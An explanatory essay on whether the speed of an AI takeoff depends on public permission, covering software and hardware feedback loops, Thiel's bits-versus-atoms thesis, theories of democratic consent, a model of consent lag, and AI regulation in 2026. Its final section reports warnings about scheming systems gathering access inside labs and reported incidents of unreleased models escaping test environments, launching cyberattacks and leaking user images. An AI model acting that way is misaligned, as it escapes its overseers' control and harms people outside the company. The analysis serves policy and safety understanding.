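# Democratic Consent and the Speed of AI Takeoff: Software Progress Compared with Physical Construction

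## AI takeoff and the argument about permission

An artificial intelligence (AI) *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from small effects on the world to very large ones. Researchers who expect a takeoff guess that it would last anywhere from a few months to a couple of decades. The length matters because courts, legislatures and voters work on their own schedules, and a six-month takeoff could be over before most of them had considered it.

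The speed of an AI takeoff may depend partly on whether the people building AI need anyone else's permission. A company can apparently rewrite its training software without telling or asking anyone outside, but to build a power station or a chip factory it needs permits, and it may also have to get through a public hearing or a local vote. This might mean that a takeoff would start fast, while progress depends on software, and slow down once it depends on land, electricity and construction. Parts of that inference may well be right, but it rests on several claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

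### From Good's machine to three feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea behind takeoff its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", which now means any very rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. He thought people would never need to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Turing had already come close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. As Benjamin Todd recalls in *How AI-driven feedback loops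 could make things very crazy, very fast*, a 2026 overview for 80,000 Hours, Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better.

Good's famous passage does not specify what the better design would be. It could be a better program for the same computer, a faster computer, or more computers, and these differ greatly in how long they take and who has to agree to them. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished them in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, an Oxford research institute.

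In the software feedback loop, AI systems take over the research and engineering inside an AI company. They find better training algorithms, generate better training data and devise better ways to tune a model after training. The next model is more capable on the same chips and does this research better. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs advanced chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. Existing factories then produce faster chips, and the AI running on those chips does better chip research. The chip production loop also needs robots, which work with AI to mine materials and to build and run chip factories. The added chips run more AI, which directs further construction.

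Each loop has a delay. For software, Forethought puts the main delay at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Tuning a finished model takes much less time, and a company could try out some of these improvements in a day. For chip technology the delay is many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then print a stock of chips. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an improved ASML machine must be built and installed before it has any effect. For chip production the delay is years, the time it takes to build a new chip factory. These delays might shrink as AI speeds up the engineering.

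The three authors expect the loops to start in the same order, software first. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can produce the training data for it themselves and already know their own workflows. Chip research depends more on know-how that passes from master to apprentice, at firms that do not build AI, and its experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production waits on robotics, which has been one of the slower areas of AI. Their rough estimates for each loop are these:

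| Feedback loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Researchers across the chip industry | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
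| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Feedback loops with longer delays are more likely to keep accelerating. The software phase is the most likely to die out, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat it as the most important phase.

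The odds depend on whether doubling the research effort that goes into a loop more than doubles the result. If it does, the next doubling has more than twice the resources behind it and arrives sooner than the last. For software, Forethought relies on an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of thinking effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, doubled effort makes the software about 2.3 times better and progress speeds up. At 0.4, it makes the software only about 1.3 times better, and progress slows after an initial burst. The odds are about even because the range includes both outcomes.

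All of these figures apply only "absent human bottlenecks like regulation". The paper adds that the true likelihood of acceleration is lower, because regulation or conflict could get in the way, but does not estimate how much lower. The figures therefore estimate how likely progress is to accelerate if nobody can refuse permission. They set regulation aside for all three loops alike, although land-use rules plainly constrain a chip factory more than a training algorithm.

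They think a software-only explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are located. A full-stack explosion, which runs on all three loops at once, is more likely than the others to involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which they say have both a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. They suspect that authoritarian countries would generally have an advantage over democracies in a full-stack explosion.

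Todd sorts the people who have thought most about AI takeoff into two camps. One, which includes many mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, emphasizes software and expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, after which chips and robots drive further progress. The other, made up largely of economists, expects software to matter little and chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues, in a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that a slow takeoff brings the big effects earlier, because AI is already changing the world on a large scale before anyone builds a superintelligent system.

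### Bits and atoms

The idea that regulation restrains physical industry but not software predates the current debate about AI. Its best-known source is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. In July 2012 he debated Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, at a conference in Aspen, and Barnett (2012) published the exchange in Fortune as *Transcript*. Thiel complained that median American wages had stagnated since 1973, after rising sixfold in the previous forty years, and he blamed the government. He said that it cost $1.3 billion to get a new drug past the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, that supersonic jets were illegal because they were noisy, and that nobody was allowed to build a nuclear power plant. The country had, he said, "outlawed everything having to do with the world of stuff" and left people free to innovate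 only in the world of bits.

Schmidt rejected most of this and blamed America's troubles on demographics and bad government. But when Thiel pressed him on why Google was holding tens of billions of dollars, he conceded that a company faces limits other than cash, including recruiting, real estate and regulation.

Thiel put the argument more neatly in 2015, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the first episode of Conversations with Tyler. "On a first cut", he said, "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". He estimated that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000 and getting a drug through the FDA perhaps a billion. He asked what would have happened to video games if their makers had needed double-blind trials to show that games did not damage the brain. Besides regulation, Thiel thought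 that failure breeds failure, since no sensible parent would now steer a child towards nuclear engineering when software has had so many successes. He did not predict an AI takeoff and called AI "slightly overhyped", though he hoped that information technology would start to change the world of atoms. He left open whether technology would outpace politics or the other way round.

*Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists Thiel's diagnosis as the leading example of a social theory, which holds that societies chose safety and caution over groundbreaking inventions. Rival physical theories hold that nature itself is the obstacle. If the physical world is hard to work with, easier permits would not speed up physical construction much during an AI takeoff.

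Matthew Yglesias replied a week after the Aspen transcript appeared, in Slate's *The Myth of the Libertarian Internet* (2012). He joked that if aircraft had advanced rapidly and computing had stood still, libertarians would have blamed government, since the internet grew out of a government defence programme, its cables run under city streets with the consent of local politicians, and its mobile networks depend on government auctions of radio spectrum. His serious point was that computing progressed quickly even though it relies on physical infrastructure, such as broadband cables, that needs permission to build.

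Yglesias's second objection is that governments differ, so an outcome caused by policy should differ from place to place. High-speed rail does, because France, Spain, Japan and China decided to build it and other countries did not. But computers advanced a lot and passenger aircraft only a little everywhere, so by this test policy did not cause the gap between them. Supersonic jets lost money even on the Atlantic routes where they were allowed. Yglesias also wondered whether the causation ran the other way, with voters forbidding supersonic flight because it did not impress them. He noted that governments were mostly welcoming self-driving cars, which did impress voters.

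The test is good, but it is hard to apply to aviation. Wherever an aircraft maker builds, it needs to sell to airlines that fly to America and Europe, so American and European rules can shape aircraft everywhere. A chip factory or a power plant stays where it is built, so comparing countries is more informative for those projects. His remark about voters also matters, because if people grant permission more readily to things that impress them, today's resistance to a project may be a poor guide to the resistance it would meet when AI is making its neighbours rich or frightening them.

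### The argument in four premises

Carried over to AI, Thiel's contrast turns into an argument like this:

1. An AI company can improve its software without permission from anyone outside.
2. Physical expansion, meaning more chip factories, power plants, data centres and robot factories, does need permission from outsiders.
3. Software improvement alone can carry AI a long way on the computers that already exist.
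4. Seeking permission adds real delay to physical expansion, on top of the time that construction takes anyway.

If all four are true, software drives a fast early phase of takeoff that nobody outside the company gets to approve, and takeoff slows once further progress depends on physical construction.

Few people state the whole argument in this form. Its parts come from different authors who mostly had other purposes, and some of them accept one premise but doubt another.

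The claim that software needs no permission has the least written support. Todd states it directly, but in a footnote that lists "there are no regulatory barriers" as one of several reasons AI research might be easier to automate than other jobs. Thiel's remark about unregulated bits is broader, but it concerned ordinary software start-ups in 2015. When Forethought explains why software would come first, it gives practical reasons about data and workflows, not legal ones. None of these writers set out to check what an AI company may lawfully do internally.

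There is more agreement about physical expansion. Thiel holds that atoms are regulated, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume the same when they expect permissive countries to do well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they suggest that authoritarian states might expand their industry faster than democracies, either because they can save and reinvest more or because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules. This supports the premise for democracies but weakens the conclusion for the world as a whole, because the physical phase could move to where permission is easy to get if the rules are much looser in some countries than in others. Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman also disagreed in 2021 about how far regulation would hold back AI's physical effects.

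The premise about existing computers has the most quantitative work behind it and the most open disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a loop in which AI keeps improving without more physical inputs. They give it a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress, and think it could multiply effective training compute by a million within a decade. Todd thinks a software loop is more likely than not, though he is unsure how far it would go. He illustrates the scale by starting with ten million digital workers. Software progress has recently let companies run more than three times as many AI models each year on the same chips, so if AI squeezed three years of that progress into one, the ten million would become about 270 million in a year. Growth in the chip stock at its recent pace would only double that number the following year, to 540 million.

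Economists in Todd's slower camp reject this premise. If software cannot go far alone, there is no fast early phase that excludes the public. The whole takeoff would depend on chips, power and robots, so outsiders would have a say from the beginning, and their permission would matter more than in the scenario the argument describes.

The last premise, that seeking permission causes real delay, is the one Thiel cares about most and the one Yglesias disputes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example of such a delay in a footnote. An FDA advisory committee met on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, despite the pandemic and efforts to hurry. One possible reason is that the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. That requirement would explain only part of the delay, and the example concerns a drug rather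 than a building, but engineering talent cannot shorten a required notice period.

The argument depends largely on how long getting permission takes compared with everything else, because the fast-then-slow pattern could arise even if nobody had to ask for permission. Forethought arrives at the same sequence from training times and construction times alone. One of its scenarios, called "bumpy", closely resembles the argument's conclusion. In it, a software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and the chip loops then start rather slowly, although they eventually become extremely fast. If a chip factory takes years to build in any case, a slow physical phase is not evidence that consent slowed it. The argument holds only if the factory takes noticeably longer to build than it would have without the need for permission.

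In the scenario Forethought calls rapid, the slow phase never appears. A large software explosion improves technology so much that the delays in the chip loops shrink before software progress visibly levels off, and the physical phase starts fast. Permission could matter most here. AI might cut the time it takes to design a factory or make its equipment, but it cannot shorten a statutory notice period unless lawmakers change the statute, so time spent seeking permission would make up a growing share of the wait as engineering speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the general point that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that does not speed up with it, and give the rigid schedules of political institutions as an example. Todd allows that there may be enough tasks robots cannot do, or are not allowed to do, to stop an industrial explosion (robots and factories building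 more robots and factories) from ever starting, but he adds that the financial and military incentives to remove such obstacles would be enormous.

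## Consent, permission and delay

The argument about takeoff depends on what counts as asking permission. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside a small town. The town might post a notice to tell the neighbours what is coming. It might hold a public hearing, where neighbours can object and officials have to listen but may still approve the building. It might let its council or voters reject the project. Or it might allow what planners call by-right construction, where a zoning code passed years earlier permits data centres on that land, so the company can build without asking anybody about this particular one.

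People describe notice, comment, the power to refuse and prior authorisation all as public consent, but they affect a builder's schedule very differently. Notice usually takes a short, fixed time, such as the 15 days before an FDA advisory committee meets. Comment takes longer, especially if officials have to answer the objections. The delay from a power to refuse has no fixed limit, because a company that loses can redesign the project and apply again, and opponents who lose can often appeal. Prior authorisation doesn't delay the project, because the town did that work earlier, when it wrote its code.

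The length of a delay is a poor guide to whether the public consented to a project. A hearing can hold up a data centre for months even if the officials had already decided, and a factory allowed under a zoning code that the whole town debated might start construction almost immediately.

### What makes permission democratic

Political philosophers study consent mainly as a possible source of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of that word. In Max Weber's sociology, a government is legitimate if the people living under it believe in its authority. In most philosophy, it is legitimate if its power is justified, whatever people believe. A takeoff would be legitimate in Weber's sense if most people went along with it, and an opinion poll could more or less settle the question. The argument about permission depends on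 the philosophical sense, because people can go along with something they had no chance to refuse.

John Locke held in 1690 that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. But this consent can be tacit, and once people have agreed to belong to a political community, they have to accept what the majority decides. Residents who vote against a data centre and lose the referendum have therefore still consented to it in Locke's sense. David Hume objected that almost every actual state began in violence. Immanuel Kant accepted the objection and turned consent into a thought experiment, in which a law passes the test if everyone could have agreed to it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought tacit consent was not enough and that citizens had to take an active part in justifying their laws.

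These tests would lead to very different judgments about AI. A wise enough policy could pass Kant's test without a vote. Rousseau thought nobody can represent another person's will, so he might have rejected a parliament's approval as well as a planning board's. Existing democracies are somewhere in between, with representatives who make the laws and voters who can replace them. That seems the sensible standard here, since the argument compares software with construction under existing institutions.

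The philosopher John Simmons distinguishes the justification of states in general from the legitimacy of any particular one. He argues that having a state may be better than having none, but that a particular state gets its right to rule only from its citizens' actual consent. The same distinction applies to AI. A company might show that its software would cure diseases and make everyone richer without showing that anyone had agreed to it.

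People can be heard without having consented. Anna Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests, let them plead their case and even allow them advocates, without giving them any power over his decisions. Residents at a public hearing are in much the same position if they have no power to refuse what is proposed.

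Democratic consent is a decision by voters, or by a body answerable to them, to allow something they could have refused. They can give it project by project or in advance, through a general law. Notice and comment do not amount to consent, though notice is necessary because nobody can agree to something they have never heard of. Some veto points (bodies or procedures that can stop or delay a project) do not provide consent either. For example, a judge appointed for life can block a factory for years even if no voter wanted that.

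One weakness of prior authorisation is that legislators may not understand what they are authorising. Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, compared the adoption of new technologies to a series of social contracts, "the terms of which are revealed only after the signing".

### Who is entitled to a say

Theories of legitimacy mostly concern states, which coerce the people who live in them. An AI company passes no laws, so it is less obvious whose consent it should seek. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, start from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas uses a huge gun to shoot sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if Americans had backed the project, people elsewhere would have had no part in a decision that changed their weather. Under the all-affected principle, everyone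 affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so those people should have had a say.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose version covered only governments, called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to the people whom a decision subjects to authority. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* ranks both principles as front-runners. A company training a model has no authority over outsiders, so under the all-subjected principle they have a say over the government that could regulate the company but none over the company itself.

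The all-affected principle also covers decisions that are plainly nobody else's business. Stilz borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all four deeply, but none of them should get a vote. Stilz thinks the same holds for organisations. Harvard's 2016 admissions decisions mattered a great deal to the 35,315 applicants it rejected, but they had no claim to help run its admissions. In her view, we must first settle who has the right to make a decision, and that right can belong to a person, a university or a self-governing nation.

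In *Proximity Principle Adieu*, Robert Goodin is much friendlier to the all-affected principle, but he agrees that it concerns only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles must decide which matters those are. So the size of AI's effects cannot by itself show that AI research needs a vote.

Stilz accepts that decision makers must take other people's interests into account, and that outside bodies should hold them to it. But she doubts that a vote is always the best way to ensure this. If Peruvian factories pollute Bolivia and both countries vote on the matter together, 30 million Peruvians can outvote 10 million Bolivians. An international commission where Bolivians could contest the pollution might protect them better, although it would give them no vote. Comment and review may therefore do people more good than a ballot in some cases, even though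 they are not consent. Fung and Gray count a duty to review people's interests as a weak, passive form of influence.

### Five hard cases

A factory built by right seems to have the public's consent, provided that the council that wrote the rule was answerable to voters and knew roughly what it was allowing. But a council that zoned a field for light industry in 1990 was probably thinking of warehouses and workshops, and it is a stretch to treat its vote as agreement to a plant where robots build more robots. This kind of consent weakens as the rule ages and technology changes, and during a takeoff a rule could be out of date within months.

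If a town refuses a data centre that most of the country wants, both sides can appeal to the all-affected principle. The town would live with the noise and the power lines, and the country would lose the computing power. One possibility is to weight the votes. Angell and Huseby discuss several schemes in *The All Affected Principle*. One gives people voting power in proportion to how much a decision affects them, and another gives everybody an equal stock of voting power to spread over many decisions as they like.

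Proportional weighting would be very hard to apply, though it sounds fair. Suppose all 10,000 residents oppose the data centre, while 60 million of the country's 100 million other citizens want it and 40 million do not. The town wins only if the decision affects each resident more than 2,000 times as much as it affects an outsider, and I doubt that anyone could measure that ratio.

Countries usually divide up the powers. A town can refuse because a higher legislature has left it that power, and the legislature can often take it back. The refusal and the override are then both democratic, although they conflict. Dividing power this way creates more veto points. Fung and Gray quote Dahl's finding that the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities, and that the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. Dahl explained this partly by the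 urge to match power to the people affected.

A legislature that considered regulating AI research, and could have done so, has arguably consented to the research if it chose not to. Debating a bill and voting it down, knowing what companies are doing, comes close to prior authorisation, but a legislature that never discusses the subject has not consented at all. In *Risk Society* (1992), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that technology mostly bypassed parliaments in this way. He used *subpolitics* to mean decisions that change society but that firms, laboratories and clinics make outside the political system. He wrote that parliaments did not vote on whether to develop microelectronics or genetic technology, and at most voted to support them for the sake of the economy. Because competition forces companies to plan in secret, politicians learn of a decision only once money and jobs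 depend on it. "Faith in progress replaces voting", Beck wrote, and he called that faith a kind of advance consent to goals and consequences that nobody has mentioned.

Beck's account is a fairly good description of an AI company that uses an unreleased model internally, but he was writing about industry in general and did not distinguish software from physical construction. The permission that physical projects need could cover rather little, since a planning board may decide where a chip factory goes, but nobody outside the company decides what the chips are for.

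The strongest case for acting without public consent is a private mathematical discovery. A mathematician working alone on paper might find a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. This would affect nearly everyone, yet hardly anyone would say she needed the public's permission to think, although the law already forbids using the method to steal from those accounts. A better training algorithm starts out as the same sort of discovery. The comparison weakens once a company runs the algorithm on thousands of chips, because the company is then building something, and because freedom of thought more clearly protects a person than a corporation's computers.

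A training run that affects everyone disturbs nobody while the calculation is under way, except perhaps through its use of electricity, so any claim to a say in it rests on what people will later do with the model. Under the all-affected principle, the whole world would have that claim. Under the all-subjected principle, outsiders would have no direct claim until the model gave the company training it power over them, when it might be too late to use the claim. If the US Congress approved the run, it would represent about one in twenty-five of the people affected.

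No one can be sure beforehand which runs will matter, so voting on each one would be impractical. Legislators could more plausibly consent to a class of runs, such as all those above a certain size, and set up a body where outsiders could contest individual ones. Stilz suggests something similar for cross-border pollution. The public would have agreed to the category through its representatives but would have almost no say over any single run.

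### Has research ever needed a vote?

An AI researcher might reply that research has never needed a vote, so AI companies are doing nothing unusual by working without one. History mostly supports this. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew substantially. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for a group that included farm workers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university answered that accepting their argument "would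 require elimination of all research with any potential practical application".

The university had a point, because almost any useful finding hurts somebody. If that were enough to require a vote, legislatures would spend most of their time on such votes, mostly without understanding what they were voting on. Winner argues that new technologies deserve the same careful attention as legislation, because they too set a framework for public life that can last for generations. He does not ask for a vote on every invention. He adds that societies have by far the most choice when a technology first arrives, and lose it once they have invested money and formed habits around the technology.

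One reply to the objection is that AI differs in scale. The harvester transformed one industry over a couple of decades, slowly enough for farm workers to organise and go to court. A fast takeoff might transform most industries in a year or two. Speed matters because the old freedom of research was checked by the time that normally passed between discovery and use, which gave the public a chance to regulate the use. A drug company can study molecules freely, but it cannot test a new drug on people until a regulator has had the chance to stop it.

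Beck described what happens when that interval disappears. Doctors control research, training and practice within the clinic, so they can apply a new result without asking anyone. Germany registered more than seventy births from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) between 1978 and 1982, and the number had passed 500 by early 1984, while expert commissions around the world were still drafting reports on the consequences. Beck thought medicine was unusual in this respect, because engineers had to apply their findings under industry's standards. An AI company that uses its newest model to help build the next one now resembles Beck's clinic. Its researchers are the model's first users, and the public may hear about the result only after several more rounds of improvement.

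The argument from scale has weaknesses. Beck noted that critics of IVF could only speculate about its consequences, because nobody could study them until doctors had gone ahead. Many people would now say that IVF turned out well and that it was lucky nobody put it to a vote in 1978. People greatly affected by a company's work also have a strong claim to have it consider their interests, but in Stilz's view that alone does not give them a claim to a vote. I think the scale of AI justifies a legislature in setting conditions for the largest projects before they begin, but not a public decision on each experiment.

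### Consent lag and engineering lag

Getting permission can take time, whether or not the permission is democratic, and the argument about takeoff requires a way to measure that time. A project's *engineering lag* is the time it would take to get from the decision to go ahead to a working project if its owners didn't have to ask anyone for permission. It includes construction and equipment delivery, or the training run for software. The *consent lag* is the extra time the project takes because its owners do have to ask outsiders. If the project actually takes *T* months and its engineering lag is *E* months, the consent lag is *T* − *E*.

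The comparison holds everything else fixed, including the money, the workforce and the standards the building must meet. If the law requires thicker walls, the time spent building them is part of the engineering lag, while any time spent waiting for an official to approve the plans is part of the consent lag. A training run that nobody outside the company has to approve has no consent lag, and Forethought estimates its engineering lag at about three months.

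The consent lag is often shorter than the permit process, because other work can go on in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, a company plans a data centre. The permit takes 12 months, and construction takes another 18 months after that. The company orders the electrical equipment on the first day, and it takes 30 months to arrive. The building and the equipment are both ready at month 30, and the site opens. Without the permit requirement, the building would have been finished at month 18, but the site would still have had to wait for the equipment until month 30, so the consent lag is zero.

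If the permit takes 24 months, the building is finished at month 42 and the site opens 12 months later than it would have otherwise. The consent lag is 12 months rather than 24 because the first 12 months of waiting do not delay the opening. Suppose instead that the permit takes 12 months but the company can't order the equipment until it has the permit, perhaps because its bank will not lend before then. The equipment arrives at month 42, and the consent lag is again 12 months.

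If the permit takes *p* months, construction *c* and equipment *e*, a company that orders equipment at the start opens after max(*p* + *c*, *e*) months, where max means the larger of the two. If no permit were required, it would open after max(*c*, *e*) months. A company that has to wait for the permit before ordering is always delayed by the full *p* months. The same procedure may therefore delay a poorer company by a year and a rich one not at all, because the rich one can afford to order equipment for a building it may never be allowed to put up.

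The formula also shows how faster engineering can lengthen the consent lag. If AI halved construction to 9 months and delivery to 15, and the permit still took 12, the site would open at month 21, when it could have opened at month 15 without the wait for a permit. The project would finish 9 months sooner than before, but the permit, which previously caused no delay, would now delay it by 6 months.

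Refusal is harder to measure. If the company gives up, the consent lag has no finite length, so it makes more sense to count the computing power or factories that were never built. If the company moves, the lag runs from the date the original site would have opened to the date its replacement opens. Suppose the town in the example refuses at month 12, and a second town takes another 12 months to approve the same building. With 18 months of construction, the site opens at month 42 instead of month 30, so the refusal has delayed it by 12 months, assuming the equipment already on order suits the new site. If the company had applied to both towns at the start, it would have opened in the second at month 30 and paid only for the extra application. The first town would still have kept the data centre out, but without delaying the country's supply of computing power.

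When a company is refused permission in one country and builds its data centre in another, the refusal may not delay construction worldwide, but the country that refused permanently loses the data centre and whatever power its legislature had over it. Companies also avoid places where they expect a refusal. An average delay calculated from permit records would leave out the projects they might have built there, because they never applied for permits.

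## Does progress inside an AI lab need anyone's permission?

AI companies must obey a growing number of laws, but as of December 2026 none of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires a company to get approval before it trains a model or uses that model to help build the next one. On this narrow point, the argument's first premise holds: an AI company can improve its software without outside permission. The premise looks less secure than it did a year ago, because in June 2026 the American government began to control who could use the most capable models, and a draft bill would let officials limit how fast AI improves, even inside the companies.

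### Reporting, release and development

Laws can restrain an AI company in three ways. Under a duty to report, the company must tell officials or the public what it is doing, but it can continue in the meantime. Under approval before release, it can train a model and use it internally, but it can't offer the model to customers until an official agrees. Under approval before development, it can't start the training or the internal use until an official agrees.

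Approval works like a building permit only if it is required before development. A town decides about a factory before construction starts, whereas a regulator who controls only releases decides about a model that already exists. This matters for the software feedback loop, which depends on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own AI. If officials took six months to approve a model for sale, the company could use it in the meantime to design its successor. The delay would cost revenue but might speed up research, since chips that would have served customers could run experiments.

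The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties to manage and report risk, and it doesn't require the European Commission to approve a model before a company trains or sells it. A company whose general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which fills in the details. LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Code is formally voluntary and that the Commission's guidelines give only its own reading of the law, though that reading carries weight because nobody else enforces these rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The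 Next Web reported that month.

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found the California and New York laws nearly identical on internal use. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, or within 24 hours under either if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

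New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the existing rule closest in timing to a building permit, but the company only identifies itself and doesn't ask for approval. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CSIS sees a consensus forming in American states and abroad around publishing safety frameworks, which is a form of reporting (*Toward a Federal Framework*).

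China's rules are stricter about release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, adopted in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. But the measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't restrict internal research. The Chinese state has other ways to influence a company, and outsiders might never hear about them.

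| Rules in December 2026 | Duty to report | Approval before release | Approval before development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, including serious incidents | No, but the Commission can restrict a model's market access | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, with quarterly summaries on internal use | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, with quarterly summaries on internal use | No | No, only registration |
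| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes | Yes, for many services open to the public | No |
| US federal practice since June 2026 | Mostly voluntary | In effect, for the most capable models | No |

### How the United States came to approve releases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, setting up voluntary early government access to AI models without a new law. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order states that nothing in the part on early access authorises a mandatory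 licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. The Center for American Progress wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it forced the models out of public use altogether. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. This consent lag of about twelve days affected OpenAI's customers, since OpenAI itself already had the model.

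The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both conclude that the voluntary programme is really involuntary pre-approval. The White House disagrees. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said in July that the government was choosing who got early access, while an official denied that it approved releases at all.

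It is hard to tell whether progress inside an AI lab needs permission, because the government has kept the rules secret. It finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the public still hadn't seen it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew which models the framework covers. The framework may also affect work done before a model is released, since Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop AI as well as how people use it.

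A writer at Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that Congress had not authorised. That is probably right, but courts won't rule on an informal request if the company agrees to it instead of suing. Voters chose the president, so his approval has some democratic basis, but it falls well short of democratic consent because voters can't judge a framework they haven't seen and Congress never voted on it. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

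### Models that stay inside the company

Controls on releasing AI models do little about models that companies use only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, warned that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them. It highlighted two risks. A company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the system could gather access and resources as it worked. Or a company might go through an intelligence explosion in private and gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

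Unreleased models have already harmed people outside the labs. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by LawAI, describes several incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In one, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Rules about releases would not have applied to these models, even though they affected people who had never been their customers.

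Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper examined four newer frameworks clause by clause, as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps.

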